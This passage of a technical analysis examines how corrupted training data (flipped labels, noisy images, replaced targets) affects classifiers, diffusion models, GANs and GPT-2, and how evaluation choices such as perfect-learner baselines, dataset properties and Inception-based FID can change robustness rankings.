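An experiment with a different kind of wrong label supports the reasoning about classifiers. Peng and Jin replaced each corrupted label with the next class in the list instead of a random one. At a corruption rate of 50%, each image is equally likely to have the correct label or the next one, so even a perfect learner can only guess between them. Guessing would halve the clean accuracy of 94.2% to 47.1%. The classifier scored 40.7%, almost the same as the diffusion model with random wrong labels. Peng and Jin attribute this drop to gradients that consistently point the wrong way. That may well be how it happens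 during training, but the even split between labels would account for most of it on its own.

### Loss, samples and top guesses

GPT-2 would score much worse if it were judged on text it generates. If a model perfectly learned half-random targets, on average half of the tokens it generated would be random picks from the whole vocabulary, and it would produce 20 tokens without a random pick about once in a million attempts (own calculation). Its loss on clean text would still rise by only 0.69 nats. Always choosing the most probable token would eliminate the problem, since the noise adds the same amount to every token's probability and leaves their order unchanged.

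A perfect learner can look unaffected, slightly worse or useless on the same corrupted data, depending on how it is scored. Peng and Jin scored the classifiers by their top guess and the diffusion models by their samples. If a classifier instead drew a class at random according to its own probabilities, it too would be right only about half the time.

Guidance gives diffusion models something close to a top guess by strengthening the influence of the requested class during generation. At a guidance scale of 2, an idealised model would weight each image by the square of the probability that its recorded label is the requested one. With half of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, this probability is 0.5 for images of the requested class and 0.056 for images of any other class. Squaring raises the share of correct images from 50% to 90% (own calculation). Real guidance only approximates this weighting,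 and Na and colleagues found that wrong labels harm guided models too. Peng and Jin don't list guidance among their generation settings.

The headline numbers also look more alike on a common scale. A rise in loss from 2.87 to 3.59 nats means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token fell from 5.7% to 2.8%, or by 51% (own calculation). The agreement of the CIFAR-10 diffusion model fell by 57%. A typical probability is different from a share of correct images, but it's hard to call one drop modest and the other catastrophic.

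### What remains after subtracting the baseline

The models did do worse than perfect learners. These are the shortfalls at a corruption rate of 50% (own calculations, made before rounding).

| | Perfect learner | Measured | Shortfall in points | Shortfall as share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, diffusion | 47.4% | 40.6% | 6.7 | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, classifier | 95.3% | 85.4% | 10.0 | 10% |
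| CIFAR-100, diffusion | 32.8% | 17.0% | 15.8 | 48% |
| CIFAR-100, classifier | 79.0% | 61.7% | 17.3 | 22% |

The classifiers fell further short of the baseline on both datasets when measured in percentage points, but the diffusion models fell further short as a share of the baseline. The first measure is the number of additional wrong answers per hundred, and the second is the fraction of the achievable score that is missing. The experiment gives no reason to prefer either. The order in points also depends on the corruption rate. At a rate of 9.1%, the diffusion models have the larger shortfall in points on both datasets.

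Chance could also change the order. Peng and Jin trained the CIFAR-10 classifier on clean labels in three experiments with the same set-up and got accuracies of 95.3%, 94.2% and 93.9%. For CIFAR-100 they got 79.0% and 75.5%. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 classifier runs, the shortfall at 50% corruption was 7.6 points instead of 10.0 (own calculation). The repeated result is close to the diffusion model's shortfall of 6.7. These numbers don't support a new ranking with classifiers at the bottom.

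GPT-2's shortfall of 0.03 nats corresponds to a probability about 3% below the baseline, or 9% in the run with fixed training (own calculation). The diffusion models' shortfall was larger. But GPT-2 was trained on billions of tokens and the diffusion models on 50,000 images, so architecture is only one of several possible reasons for the difference.

It is unclear why the diffusion models fell short. One possibility is that they learned to rely less on unreliable labels. A model that ignored the labels would match the requested class 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Image quality suffered little, with FID rising from 3.49 to 3.62 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.38 to 6.28 on CIFAR-100. Because the flips are random and the images undamaged, a perfect learner would produce the same overall mix of images and have the same FID, so the increase on CIFAR-100 reflects a small real loss of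 quality.

Peng and Jin acknowledge that no common metric exists for text, images and classification, so they measure how much each model degrades relative to its own clean baseline. This accounts for different starting points, but the same corruption still lowers a perfect learner's score on one metric and leaves it unchanged on another.

They also defend comparing classifiers with diffusion models, arguing that the corruption damages only the link between images and labels in both. The stable FID supports this for diffusion models. For the classifiers, they show that the predicted classes remained evenly distributed even when many individual predictions were wrong. I think this is a good argument about where the damage lies, but equal damage to that link would still give very different numbers when diffusion models are scored on sampled images and classifiers on their top guesses.

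### Does a richer input protect a model?

The baseline for agreement, meaning the agreement a perfect learner would reach, doesn't depend on how rich the condition is. If half the training images had another image's detailed caption instead of a wrong class name, a perfect learner would still draw the wrong thing about half the time. Richness can therefore explain only how far models fall below that baseline, which is the smaller part of the drop.

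Peng and Jin tested this principle on translation and summarisation. For both tasks, they used the same kind of Transformer, which takes a source text and generates its output one token at a time. They also kept the network, vocabulary size, number of training steps and number of training examples (287,113) the same. Of the English sentences to be translated into German, 99.9% have at most 153 tokens, whereas the equivalent limit for the news articles to be summarised is 2,343. To corrupt the data, Peng and Jin replaced whole translations or summaries with the output of a model they had trained only briefly.

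When half the targets were replaced, the loss rose from 2.55 to 3.35 for translation and from 3.39 to 3.99 for summarisation. Peng and Jin report these as increases of 31.5% and 17.9%, and conclude that the richer input protected the summarisation model. The percentages exaggerate the gap because summarisation started from a higher loss. The increases were 0.80 and 0.61 nats (own calculation), so the summarisation model was still more robust, but by a smaller margin.

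Neither increase is what a perfect learner would show. The limit of −ln(1 − e) applies to each item that could have been replaced, which here is a whole translation rather than a token. A perfect learner could tell from the opening words whether it was continuing a good translation or a bad one, so it would lose at most 0.693 nats on the whole sentence. That is 0.03 nats per token for a 25-token sentence, while the measured increase was 0.80. These autoregressive models therefore fell much further short of their baseline than GPT-2 did.

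In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), the noise also need not be scattered, because the paper describes the training text of its GPT-2 models as clean data joined to random noise. If the noise comes in long stretches, a perfect learner can identify it from the preceding tokens and loses almost nothing on clean text. In Peng and Jin's GPT-2 experiment, the preceding tokens were always clean, so a learner could not use them to tell whether the next target would be random. Two studies could therefore both report "5% noise" for the same language model and have quite different baselines.

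The large shortfalls in translation and summarisation may come from a shortage of correct examples. The number of training steps was fixed, so at 50% corruption the models processed only half as many correct targets. This doesn't explain why translation suffered more, and source length is only one possible reason. The tasks also differ in the language and length of the output, and the briefly trained models may have made worse mistakes in one task than in the other. Peng and Jin accept that the tasks are fundamentally different. They thought varying the input within one task would be less informative, because a summariser might learn to copy and longer translation inputs would also make the outputs longer. The result is compatible with their principle, but other differences between the tasks could also explain it.

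### More training for the corrupted models

Keeping the number of correct examples constant requires training longer on corrupted data. At a corruption rate of 50%, the ImageNet classifier trained for 600 passes through the data instead of 300. Peng and Jin also trained it with a fixed training budget, where incorrect labels replace correct ones.

| ImageNet accuracy | Longer training | Fixed budget |
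|---|---|---|
| 0% wrong labels | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| 9.1% | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| 23.1% | 73.6% | 72.3% |
| 33.3% | 73.7% | 71.9% |
| 50% | 74.8% | 71.1% |

Wrong labels appear to help slightly in one column and to hurt in the other. Peng and Jin attribute the improvement to the additional training, but they don't report the result needed to confirm this, from a classifier trained on clean labels for 600 passes. The right budget depends on the question. Longer training shows what happens if someone adds bad data to a good dataset and has enough compute to process all of it, while the fixed budget shows what happens if bad data displaces good data.

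GPT-2 also needed larger batches. With the original batch size of about 0.49 million tokens, training failed to converge at corruption rates of 33.3% and 50%. Peng and Jin made the batch twice as large at 33.3% and twelve times as large at 50%, with correspondingly fewer steps. They see this as support for their account of how gradients cancel, and it probably is, but it also means that GPT-2's robustness at these rates depended on changing the batch size. For the diffusion models they list a single batch size of 128 images. If they had kept the batch size fixed for GPT-2 as well, the language model would have been the one that failed, and we don't know whether larger batches would have helped the diffusion models.

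### Training diffusion models to recover the clean labels

A diffusion model that reproduces wrong labels faithfully has succeeded under the corrupted target. Na and colleagues changed the training so that it aims at the clean target instead. Their method rests on a relationship between what a denoising network learns from corrupted labels and what it should learn from clean ones. For a partly noised image x_t with recorded label ỹ,

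s(x_t | ỹ) = Σ_y w_y · s(x_t | y), with w_y = p(true class is y | ỹ, x_t).

At each step, the network estimates the score s, the direction in which the image would become more probable. The score for a corrupted label is thus a weighted average of the scores for the true classes.

To find the weights, Na and colleagues train a classifier on noised images and combine its output with a table of how often each label gets confused with every other. They then run the denoising network for every plausible class, average the outputs with these weights, and compare the average with the usual training target. Only the average has to fit the corrupted labels, so the output for each class can move towards the clean one. They prove that it reaches the clean output in the ideal case if the confusion table is invertible. For random flips, the table is invertible unless the labels carry no information.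 At generation time the weights are no longer needed, and the network receives the requested class.

The weights have to depend on the image and its noise level. When there is little noise, the class is clear from the image, so one weight is close to 1. When there is a lot of noise, the weights are close to the overall confusion rates. GANs can be trained using only the confusion rates. *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) builds a model of the label flips into the training of a conditional GAN, so that the discriminator compares real images with corrupted labels to generated images with equally corrupted labels. AmbientGAN takes a similar approach to damaged pixels.

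With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, Na and colleagues' method reduced class-wise FID from 30.45 to 15.92. Class-wise FID is calculated for each class separately and then averaged, so it gets worse when a model generates images of the wrong class. Ordinary FID got slightly worse, from 2.07 to 2.43, and on CIFAR-100 it doubled from 3.36 to 6.85, so by that measure alone the method would seem to do harm.

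Chen, Dobbie and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions*, found that this method breaks down when most labels are wrong. Their own method doesn't need a confusion table. Each training image starts with a blank label, which a small addition to the denoising network gradually fills in by predicting the recorded label. Networks tend to learn consistent patterns before they memorise exceptions, so the early predictions are often better than the recorded labels, and the method stops updating them before the network memorises the errors. It also adds random noise to the new labels during training, which is essential. At 40% wrong labels, class-wise FID was 10.64 with the added noise and 37.09 without it, which is worse than with ordinary training.

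| Class-wise FID | 0% wrong | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 10.23 | 16.21 | 30.45 | 51.69 | 79.42 |
| CIFAR-10, Na and colleagues | – | 12.16 | 15.92 | 41.56 | 78.98 |
| CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues | – | 10.24 | 10.64 | 33.53 | 68.39 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary training | 66.97 | 79.91 | 100.04 | 117.75 | 146.97 |
| CIFAR-100, Na and colleagues | – | 78.71 | 93.24 | – | – |
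| CIFAR-100, Chen and colleagues | – | 71.57 | 76.56 | 104.34 | 133.09 |

On CIFAR-10, the newer method almost removes the effect of 40% wrong labels. At that corruption rate, the training method makes a difference of nearly 20 points, even though all these models are diffusion models.

Correcting for wrong labels can also change which architecture scores better. Na and colleagues compared their models with GANs on CIFAR-10, again with 40% of the labels flipped at random. An ordinary GAN had a class-wise FID of 53.26, and an ordinary diffusion model had 30.45. A GAN with the correction scored 27.03, better than the ordinary diffusion model, even though its standard FID was five times as high (11.08 against 2.07). The corrected diffusion model beat both. When the wrong labels came only from similar classes, such as cats labelled as dogs, the ordinary diffusion model beat the corrected GAN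 by 15.18 to 26.29.

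## Why does the dataset change which model looks robust?

Changing the dataset can reverse a robustness ranking even when the models, the corruption and the score stay the same. The table shows how much motion blur raised FID on each of the four datasets in *Diffusion-C* (own calculation). A negative number means the model matched the blurred images better than it matched the clean ones.

| Change in FID with motion blur | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
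|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 4.66 | 7.90 | −7.26 | −14.49 |
| DCGAN | 44.05 | 145.49 | −38.06 | 4.73 |
| WGAN-GP | 12.12 | 18.77 | 10.32 | −35.73 |

On CIFAR-10, the order from best to worst is DCGAN, DDPM, WGAN-GP. On CIFAR-100 the order is reversed, although both datasets contain the same number of small photographs at the same resolution. Each score comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

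A dataset can be difficult in at least four ways. Its images may vary widely, it may have few images or many classes, or models may score so badly on the clean images that their scores can't get much worse. Each of these can affect one architecture more than another.

A dataset's difficulty also depends on how its images are represented. In *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?*, Plocher, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of generator on ImageNet for the same number of steps, but with different image representations. The FID was 43.60 with raw pixels, 15.98 with compressed codes from a VAE, and 6.43 with features from DINOv2, a network that learned to describe images without labels. The same dataset may therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a GAN that works on pixels and a diffusion model that works on compressed codes.

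### How varied the images are

Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, tested how FID responds to better images on different reference sets. They used only the text-to-image diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5 and varied the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50 in increments of five. More steps generally gave better images according to ImageReward, an automatic score for the quality of single images. For each of six reference sets, they generated one image per real image, using a matching caption.

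On FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, which contain only faces, FID fell as the images improved. On ImageNet and two collections of everyday scenes, COCO and Flickr30K, FID rose instead. The result for MJHQ-30K, a set of pictures made with the image generator Midjourney, was in between.

Lee and Pak tried to explain the difference with two properties of the reference features. The first is the mean kNN log-density, which measures how close together the images lie. For each image x_i, one finds the distance d_k to its k-th nearest neighbour (they used k = 80) and averages over all n images:

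⟨−log d_k⟩ = (1/n) · Σ_i −log d_k(x_i).

A higher value means a more concentrated dataset. The second property, effective rank, measures how many directions the features spread over. One subtracts the mean from the features, calculates the singular values of the resulting matrix (the amount of spread in each direction) and divides them by their sum to get shares p_i. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ_i p_i · log p_i).

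If the features spread equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others, the effective rank is 100. An uneven spread over those 100 directions gives a lower value.

| Reference set | Log-density | Effective rank | FID as images improve | Source of captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | −2.36 | 1,220 | falls | automatic |
| FFHQ | −2.48 | 1,243 | falls | automatic |
| COCO | −2.67 | 1,337 | rises | people |
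| ImageNet | −2.68 | 1,431 | rises | class names |
| MJHQ-30K | −2.74 | 1,341 | in between | Midjourney prompts |
| Flickr30K | −2.80 | 1,341 | rises | people |

They then fitted a multilevel model, which gives each dataset its own line relating FID to the number of steps. The slope for dataset j is

β_j = γ₀ + γ₁ · Z_j + u_j,

where Z_j is its density or effective rank and u_j is the part of the slope that Z_j doesn't explain. Comparing the variance of u_j with and without Z_j gives the share of slope variance explained. This was 70.7% for density and 66.1% for effective rank. With ImageReward in place of the number of steps, the shares were 54.8% and 53.0%.

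The effect persisted when Lee and Pak changed the score. With DINOv2 features instead of Inception features, density explained 82.7% and effective rank 83.7%. With KID (Kernel Inception Distance), which compares Inception features without assuming they follow a bell curve, density explained 76.3% and effective rank 59.6%.

The analysis contains 48 FID values, but these percentages rest on only six slopes, one per dataset. Density and effective rank correlate at −0.79 across the six datasets (own calculation), so they largely describe the same contrast between faces and everything else. Other differences fit this contrast too. Only the face sets have automatic captions, and Lee and Pak note that the generator may suit some subjects better than others. A random ordering of the six datasets would put both face sets together at one end in 2 out of 15 cases. Density also misplaces MJHQ-30K, which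 is less dense than COCO and ImageNet but had a less unfavourable slope.

It is therefore well supported that FID responded differently to better images on these six sets, but density and effective rank are only plausible explanations. It would be unwise to use them to correct FID on a seventh dataset. Lee and Pak's own simplified calculation doesn't settle the matter either. It assumes that the reference features spread evenly in r of D directions and that the generator adds noise of strength λ in every direction, which gives

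FD = Dλ² + 2r(1 − √(1 + λ²)) ≈ (D − r)λ².

With D = 2,048 and λ = 0.1, the distance is 8.3 at the effective rank of CelebA-HQ (r = 1,220) and 6.2 at that of ImageNet (r = 1,431) (own calculation). The same damage would then produce a distance a third larger on CelebA-HQ. But in this calculation the distance always rises with the noise, so it can't explain why FID got worse on some datasets as the images improved.

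Lee and Pak's results suggest how a dataset's variety could change a robustness ranking, although they neither corrupted training data nor compared architectures. They also measured precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover. FID was more closely related to precision on the face sets and to recall on ImageNet, Flickr30K and COCO. If corruption made a GAN produce fewer kinds of image and a diffusion model produce less realistic ones, the diffusion model might look less robust on faces and the GAN less robust on everyday scenes, even if each model suffered the same damage on both datasets.

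Rankings by diversity can also change between datasets without any corruption. *EvalGIM* (2024) found that one latent diffusion model's output was among the most diverse on GeoDE, a geographically representative collection of photographs, but the least diverse on COCO and ImageNet.

### How many images there are

More images give a model more evidence for distinguishing the clean signal from the corruption. In *How much is a noisy image worth?*, Daras, Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis (2024) trained diffusion models to generate clean images from noisy versions of CIFAR-10 (60,000 images), CelebA-HQ (30,000) and ImageNet (about 1.3 million). A network trained only on noisy images is not directly trained to remove noise weaker than that already in the data. Full sampling still uses the network to remove this weaker noise in its last steps. Truncated sampling stops at the noise level of the data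 and uses the network to estimate the clean image in one step. A third version uses full sampling after consistency training, which adds a loss that makes the network's estimates at low noise levels agree with those at higher ones.

| Dataset and clean FID | Noise level | Full sampling | Truncated sampling | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1.99 | 0.05 | 8.78 | 4.53 | 2.82 |
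| CIFAR-10, 1.99 | 0.20 | 60.73 | 12.12 | 11.93 |
| CelebA-HQ, 2.40 | 0.05 | 12.77 | 6.73 | 5.50 |
| CelebA-HQ, 2.40 | 0.20 | 61.14 | 13.90 | 12.97 |
| ImageNet, 1.41 | 0.05 | 2.39 | 2.53 | 2.26 |
| ImageNet, 1.41 | 0.20 | 18.08 | 6.03 | 5.32 |

At a noise level of 0.05, truncated sampling performs better than full sampling on CIFAR-10 and CelebA-HQ but slightly worse on ImageNet. The ranking therefore depends on the dataset even when two diffusion methods differ only in how they generate images.

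Daras and colleagues observe that the same noise does less damage as datasets grow. They expected this because unlimited noisy data would in theory be enough to recover the clean distribution. The scores with consistency training fit this pattern at a noise level of 0.20, where FID rose by 9.9 points on CIFAR-10, 10.6 on CelebA-HQ and 3.9 on ImageNet (own calculation). At 0.05, however, FID rose by 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 on ImageNet, which has over twenty times as many images. The datasets also differ in subject and resolution, so size is only one possible reason for the differences.

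The dataset also affects whether training on a few clean images works better than training on many noisy ones. On CelebA-HQ, training on a clean tenth of the images gave a better FID than training on all of them with noise at 0.20 (11.92 against 12.97). The noisy set did better on CIFAR-10 (11.93 against 17.30) and, by a larger ratio, on ImageNet (5.32 against 10.57). Combining the clean tenth with noisy versions of the rest beat both on every dataset, with FIDs of 2.75 on CelebA-HQ, 2.81 on CIFAR-10 and 1.68 on ImageNet.

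Language models allow a cleaner test of dataset size, because researchers can draw different amounts of text from the same source. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared autoregressive models with diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. Each model had a billion parameters and trained on 96 billion tokens, of which between 0.5 and 96 billion were distinct and the rest were repeats. The diffusion models overtook the autoregressive ones during training when there was little distinct text, but with more than about 1.5 billion distinct tokens they had not done so by the end of training.

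Ni and colleagues also trained both architectures on a billion distinct tokens of low, medium or high quality. Both did better with higher-quality text, but the diffusion model then took slightly longer to overtake the autoregressive one, which they interpreted as a sign that autoregressive models are more sensitive to quality. This would make diffusion more robust for text, contrary to the ranking Peng and Jin proposed. The evidence is weak, though, because the shift was small and the quality tiers don't specify how the text was corrupted.

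Diffusion models' advantage on small datasets may not come from their architecture either. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) likewise found that diffusion models outperform autoregressive ones when trained repeatedly on limited text. But *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of this advantage to randomly removing tokens during training, and reports that autoregressive models can match it with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). Ni and colleagues found that masking and dropout helped their autoregressive models, but not enough to match diffusion models.

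### When a model copies its training set

On a small dataset, a model may reproduce individual training images instead of learning what they have in common. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, explain why this is the mathematically optimal result of ordinary diffusion training. For a partly noised image z, the ideal network moves towards a weighted average of the training images x_n, with weights

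w_n ∝ exp(−||α·x_n − z||² / 2σ²),

where α is the factor by which the method has scaled the image and σ is the strength of the added noise. As the noise decreases, the nearest training image receives almost all the weight, and generation ends at a copy of it. If that image is foggy, so is the copy.

Real networks approach this ideal only under some conditions. Gu and colleagues counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. After very long training on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, over 90% of the images an EDM diffusion model generated were copies, but none were when it was trained on all 50,000. The number of images a network can copy also depends on the network and the resolution. A standard network could copy about 1,000 images at 32 × 32 pixels and about 8,000 at 8 × 8. A network two and a half times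 as wide could copy about 5,000 at 32 × 32.

A model that copies its training images can look robust. Gu and colleagues found that FID is close to its best possible value when a model copies much of its training set. Under the corrupted target, such a model would appear to cope almost perfectly with any damage. Under the clean target, it would score roughly the perfect-learner baseline, because its output has the same corruption as the training set. If a diffusion model copies 2,000 noisy images and a GAN trained on the same images does not, the difference between their robustness drops would partly reflect how much each memorises, and it could disappear with 50,000 images.

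The effect of training time also depends on the size of the dataset. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) finds that a diffusion model starts to generate good new images at one point in training and starts to copy its training images at a later one, and that the gap between the two grows with the training set. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) notes that, in theory, the time until copying begins is proportional to the number of images. Training for longer to compensate for corrupted examples, as Peng and Jin did, could therefore be harmless on a large dataset but lead to copying on a small one.

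Using more distinct labels makes a model more likely to copy its training images, even if the labels are random. Gu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that about 10% of generated images were copies when all training images had the same label, but over 90% were when each had one of 1,000 random labels. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports the same tendency when the classes are groups of similar images. An experiment that adds classes may therefore also increase memorisation.

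Corruption can reduce copying if the training method corrects for the corruption. In *Ambient Diffusion*, generated images were less similar to their nearest neighbours in the dataset when more pixels were missing. *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie* (2024) also found less copying after training on noisy images than after training on clean ones. The ideal network described by Gu and colleagues reproduces the images it is trained on, but these methods train a model to generate clean images that never appear in full in the training data.

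### How many classes there are

Peng and Jin derived a formula for how much information randomly flipped labels lose. If there are n equally common classes and each label is wrong with probability e, the share of label information lost is

[−(1 − e) · log₂(1 − e) − e · log₂ e + e · log₂(n − 1)] / log₂ n.

The first two terms in the numerator measure the uncertainty about whether a label is wrong. The third measures the uncertainty about which of the other n − 1 classes is the true one. The denominator is the information in a correct label.

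For e = 0.5, the first two terms add to 1 bit. With 10 classes, the loss is (1 + 0.5 · log₂ 9) / log₂ 10 = 2.58 / 3.32, or 78%. With 100 classes, it is (1 + 0.5 · log₂ 99) / log₂ 100 = 4.31 / 6.64, or 65%. Each label still carries 0.74 bits with 10 classes and 2.33 bits with 100 (own calculations). By this formula alone, flipped labels should do less harm on CIFAR-100.

In Peng and Jin's diffusion experiments, agreement with the requested class fell by 74% of its clean value on CIFAR-100 and by 57% on CIFAR-10, although the fall in percentage points was slightly smaller on CIFAR-100 (48 against 53; own calculations). The perfect-learner baseline doesn't explain the larger relative fall either, since it drops by about half on both datasets.

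The formula accounts only for the labels. It leaves out the number of images per class, which drops from 5,000 in CIFAR-10 to 500 in CIFAR-100, giving a model far fewer examples of each class to learn from. It also leaves out how similar the classes are, how well the model generated them before the corruption, and what the images reveal about their class. The small number of images per class is a likely reason for the additional damage, but this comparison can't separate its effect from those of the other factors.

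Peng and Jin did not study the number of classes separately because it is confounded with dataset size and model capacity. For their ImageNet classifiers, going from 10 classes to 1,000 also multiplied the number of images by about a hundred. At a corruption rate of 50%, they doubled the batch size for the 10-class subset, quadrupled it for the 100-class subset and left it unchanged for the full dataset.

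Even on clean data, some models handle many classes better than others. *StudioGAN* (2022) compared two GANs, BigGAN and StyleGAN2, on CIFAR-10, on three subsets of ImageNet that differ in how easily a classifier recognises the images, and on the full ImageNet dataset.

| FID on clean images | CIFAR-10 | Easy subset | Medium subset | Hard subset | Full ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 4.16 | 18.64 | 24.99 | 24.40 | 20.57 |
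| StyleGAN2 | 3.78 | 22.21 | 23.28 | 21.88 | 33.40 |

*StudioGAN* concludes that StyleGAN2 becomes harder to train as the number of classes grows. The full dataset also has more images and a higher resolution (128 pixels instead of 64), so the number of classes may not be the only cause. If a model struggles with many classes, random label flips could hurt it more than other models, because they put images of every class under each label.

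### How much room the clean score leaves

Agreement for Peng and Jin's diffusion models could fall by up to 84 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 64 on CIFAR-100 before reaching chance (10% and 1%, respectively). With half the labels wrong, it fell by 64% of that range on CIFAR-10 and 75% on CIFAR-100 (own calculations).

A dataset can distort a comparison between architectures if it spreads out their clean scores. For example, a GAN and a diffusion model might both reach 94% on CIFAR-10, but only 30% and 65% on CIFAR-100. If corruption made both models ignore the labels, their scores would fall to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Both would lose 84 points on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the GAN would lose 29 points and the diffusion model 64. The GAN would look more robust there even though both models had failed entirely. Dividing each loss by the gap between the clean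 score and chance removes this distortion, but FID has no fixed chance level.

### Controlling for the dataset

Researchers should compare architectures' robustness drops only within a dataset, and can then check whether the same architecture has the smaller drop on several datasets. In the motion blur scores above, DDPM's score increases less than DCGAN's on three of the four datasets, and less than WGAN-GP's on a different three. If the two models being compared were equally robust and each dataset were a fair coin toss, DDPM would have the smaller increase on at least three of the four datasets 31% of the time (own calculation), so four datasets can't establish much unless the differences are large and consistent.

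To find out which property of a dataset matters, one has to vary it while keeping the others fixed. To test size, one can train every architecture on random subsets of one dataset at the same resolution and corruption rate. Testing the number of classes takes two comparisons, because changing it also changes either the total number of images or the number per class. Ten CIFAR-100 classes with 500 images each make only 5,000 images, compared with 50,000 in the full dataset. Keeping the total at 50,000 would require 5,000 images per class. Running both comparisons can show whether the number of classes has an effect beyond the number of images. Diffusion models can start copying training images from subsets as small as 5,000, so the experiment should include a nearest-neighbour test for copies.

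Lee and Pak recommend reporting density and effective rank alongside FID when the reference set contains many kinds of image. Corruption can make images more alike, so in corruption experiments it makes sense to report density and effective rank for both the clean and the corrupted images.

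## How much does the ranking depend on the feature extractor and the distance?

A ranking by FID depends on the features that Inception-v3 extracts from the images. Bae and colleagues used FID throughout *Diffusion-C*, even for handwritten digits, although Inception-v3 was trained to classify photographs. A different feature extractor, or a different way of comparing the features, might have ranked DDPM and the two GANs differently.

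### Two kinds of bias

A feature extractor can favour one architecture's images. Suppose diffusion models leave a faint texture in their images, GANs don't, and an extractor is far more sensitive to this texture than people are. The diffusion model's score is then too high. An extractor can also react too weakly or too strongly to one kind of corruption, regardless of which model made the images.

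A robustness drop subtracts the clean score from the corrupted one, so the first bias cancels out if it is equally large in both conditions. But blurry training images might lead the diffusion model to produce blurry pictures in which the texture hardly shows, and the bias would then be smaller in the corrupted condition.

| Invented example, clean target | Clean training data | Blurred training data | Increase |
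|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, no bias | 20 | 26 | 6 |
| Diffusion, no bias | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| Diffusion, bias of 4 in both conditions | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Diffusion, bias of 4 on clean and 1 on blurred data | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The constant bias leaves the increase at 8, so the GAN is correctly ranked as more robust. The changing bias reduces the increase to 5, which wrongly makes the diffusion model look more robust.

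A constant bias also distorts the ratio of the two scores, which drops from 2.6 to 1.9. If the extractor instead multiplies both of the diffusion model's distances by 1.5, the ratio stays at 2.6 but the increase grows from 8 to 12. Neither the ratio nor the increase is therefore reliable unless one knows what form the bias takes.

The second kind of bias affects the ranking when models handle the same corruption differently. Suppose the training photos are grainy, and a GAN reproduces the grain while a VAE smooths it away along with some fine detail. If the outputs are compared with clean photos, an extractor that is not very sensitive to grain favours the GAN, and one that is not very sensitive to blur favours the VAE.

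### How Inception underrated diffusion models

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, found a bias of the first kind in Inception-v3. They collected images from 41 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ or photographs of bedrooms. More than a thousand paid participants judged whether individual images were real or generated, giving 207,000 answers. How often people were wrong about a model's images served as the measure of their realism. Stein and colleagues compared these results with 17 automatic metrics and tried nine feature extractors.

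Human judges rated images from diffusion models the most realistic on three of the datasets and level with those from GANs on FFHQ, but FID often ranked GANs higher. Outside CIFAR-10, no common metric based on Inception features correlated strongly with the human judgments. Replacing Inception-v3 with a large version of DINOv2 removed most of the disagreement.

Stein and colleagues found evidence that a lack of variety doesn't explain why the diffusion models ranked lower by FID than by the participants' judgments of realism. FID also rewards variety, which the participants couldn't judge from single images. But on ImageNet, GigaGAN, a large GAN, had a better FID than most of the diffusion models, even though its variety within each class was less like that of the real images than theirs was.

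These models were all trained on uncorrupted images, so the results show a bias in clean scores but not whether or how that bias changes when the training data is corrupted. Comparing robustness requires knowing this.

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) points out that Inception-v3's features are only one linear step away from its scores for the ImageNet classes. Because ImageNet has no class for faces, FID on portraits depends mainly on areas outside the face, where the network detects objects such as seat belts and bow ties.

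They then tested whether FID could improve without any improvement in the images. They generated images with StyleGAN2, grouped them by Inception-v3's top predicted class, and kept as many images from each class as there were in the real set. FID fell by about 10%, even though every selected image came from the same generator.

| Change in Fréchet distance after matching classes | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
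|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | −11.3% | −8.5% | −0.7% | −0.7% |
| Cats | −10.7% | −8.4% | −1.0% | −1.2% |
| Cars | −8.5% | −3.2% | −0.4% | −0.3% |
| Places | −9.3% | −10.5% | −3.2% | −1.1% |
| Dogs | −8.4% | −3.8% | −0.4% | −2.1% |

The distance computed with features from ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, fell nearly as much on some datasets. The distances hardly changed with features from SwAV, which was trained without class labels, or CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions.

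This can distort a comparison of models. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe a GAN whose discriminator included a network pretrained on ImageNet. The GAN's FID was comparable to StyleGAN2's, but people rated its images worse. Corruption could have a similar effect if it changes which classes Inception-v3 detects in a model's output, because part of the change in FID would then come from the mix of classes rather than from visible damage.

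### When damage improves the score

FID doesn't always rise with damage when the damage is slight, although Heusel and colleagues found that it rose with every increase. Jeevan, Nixon and Sethi (2024), in *Normalizing Flow Based Metric for Image Generation*, mixed small amounts of random noise into CIFAR-10 images, and some of the noisier images got better FID scores than less noisy ones. They note that Jayasumana and colleagues had already seen FID move in the wrong direction with subtle distortions. On CelebA-HQ, FID rose steadily but barely changed between 0.1% and 0.5% noise.

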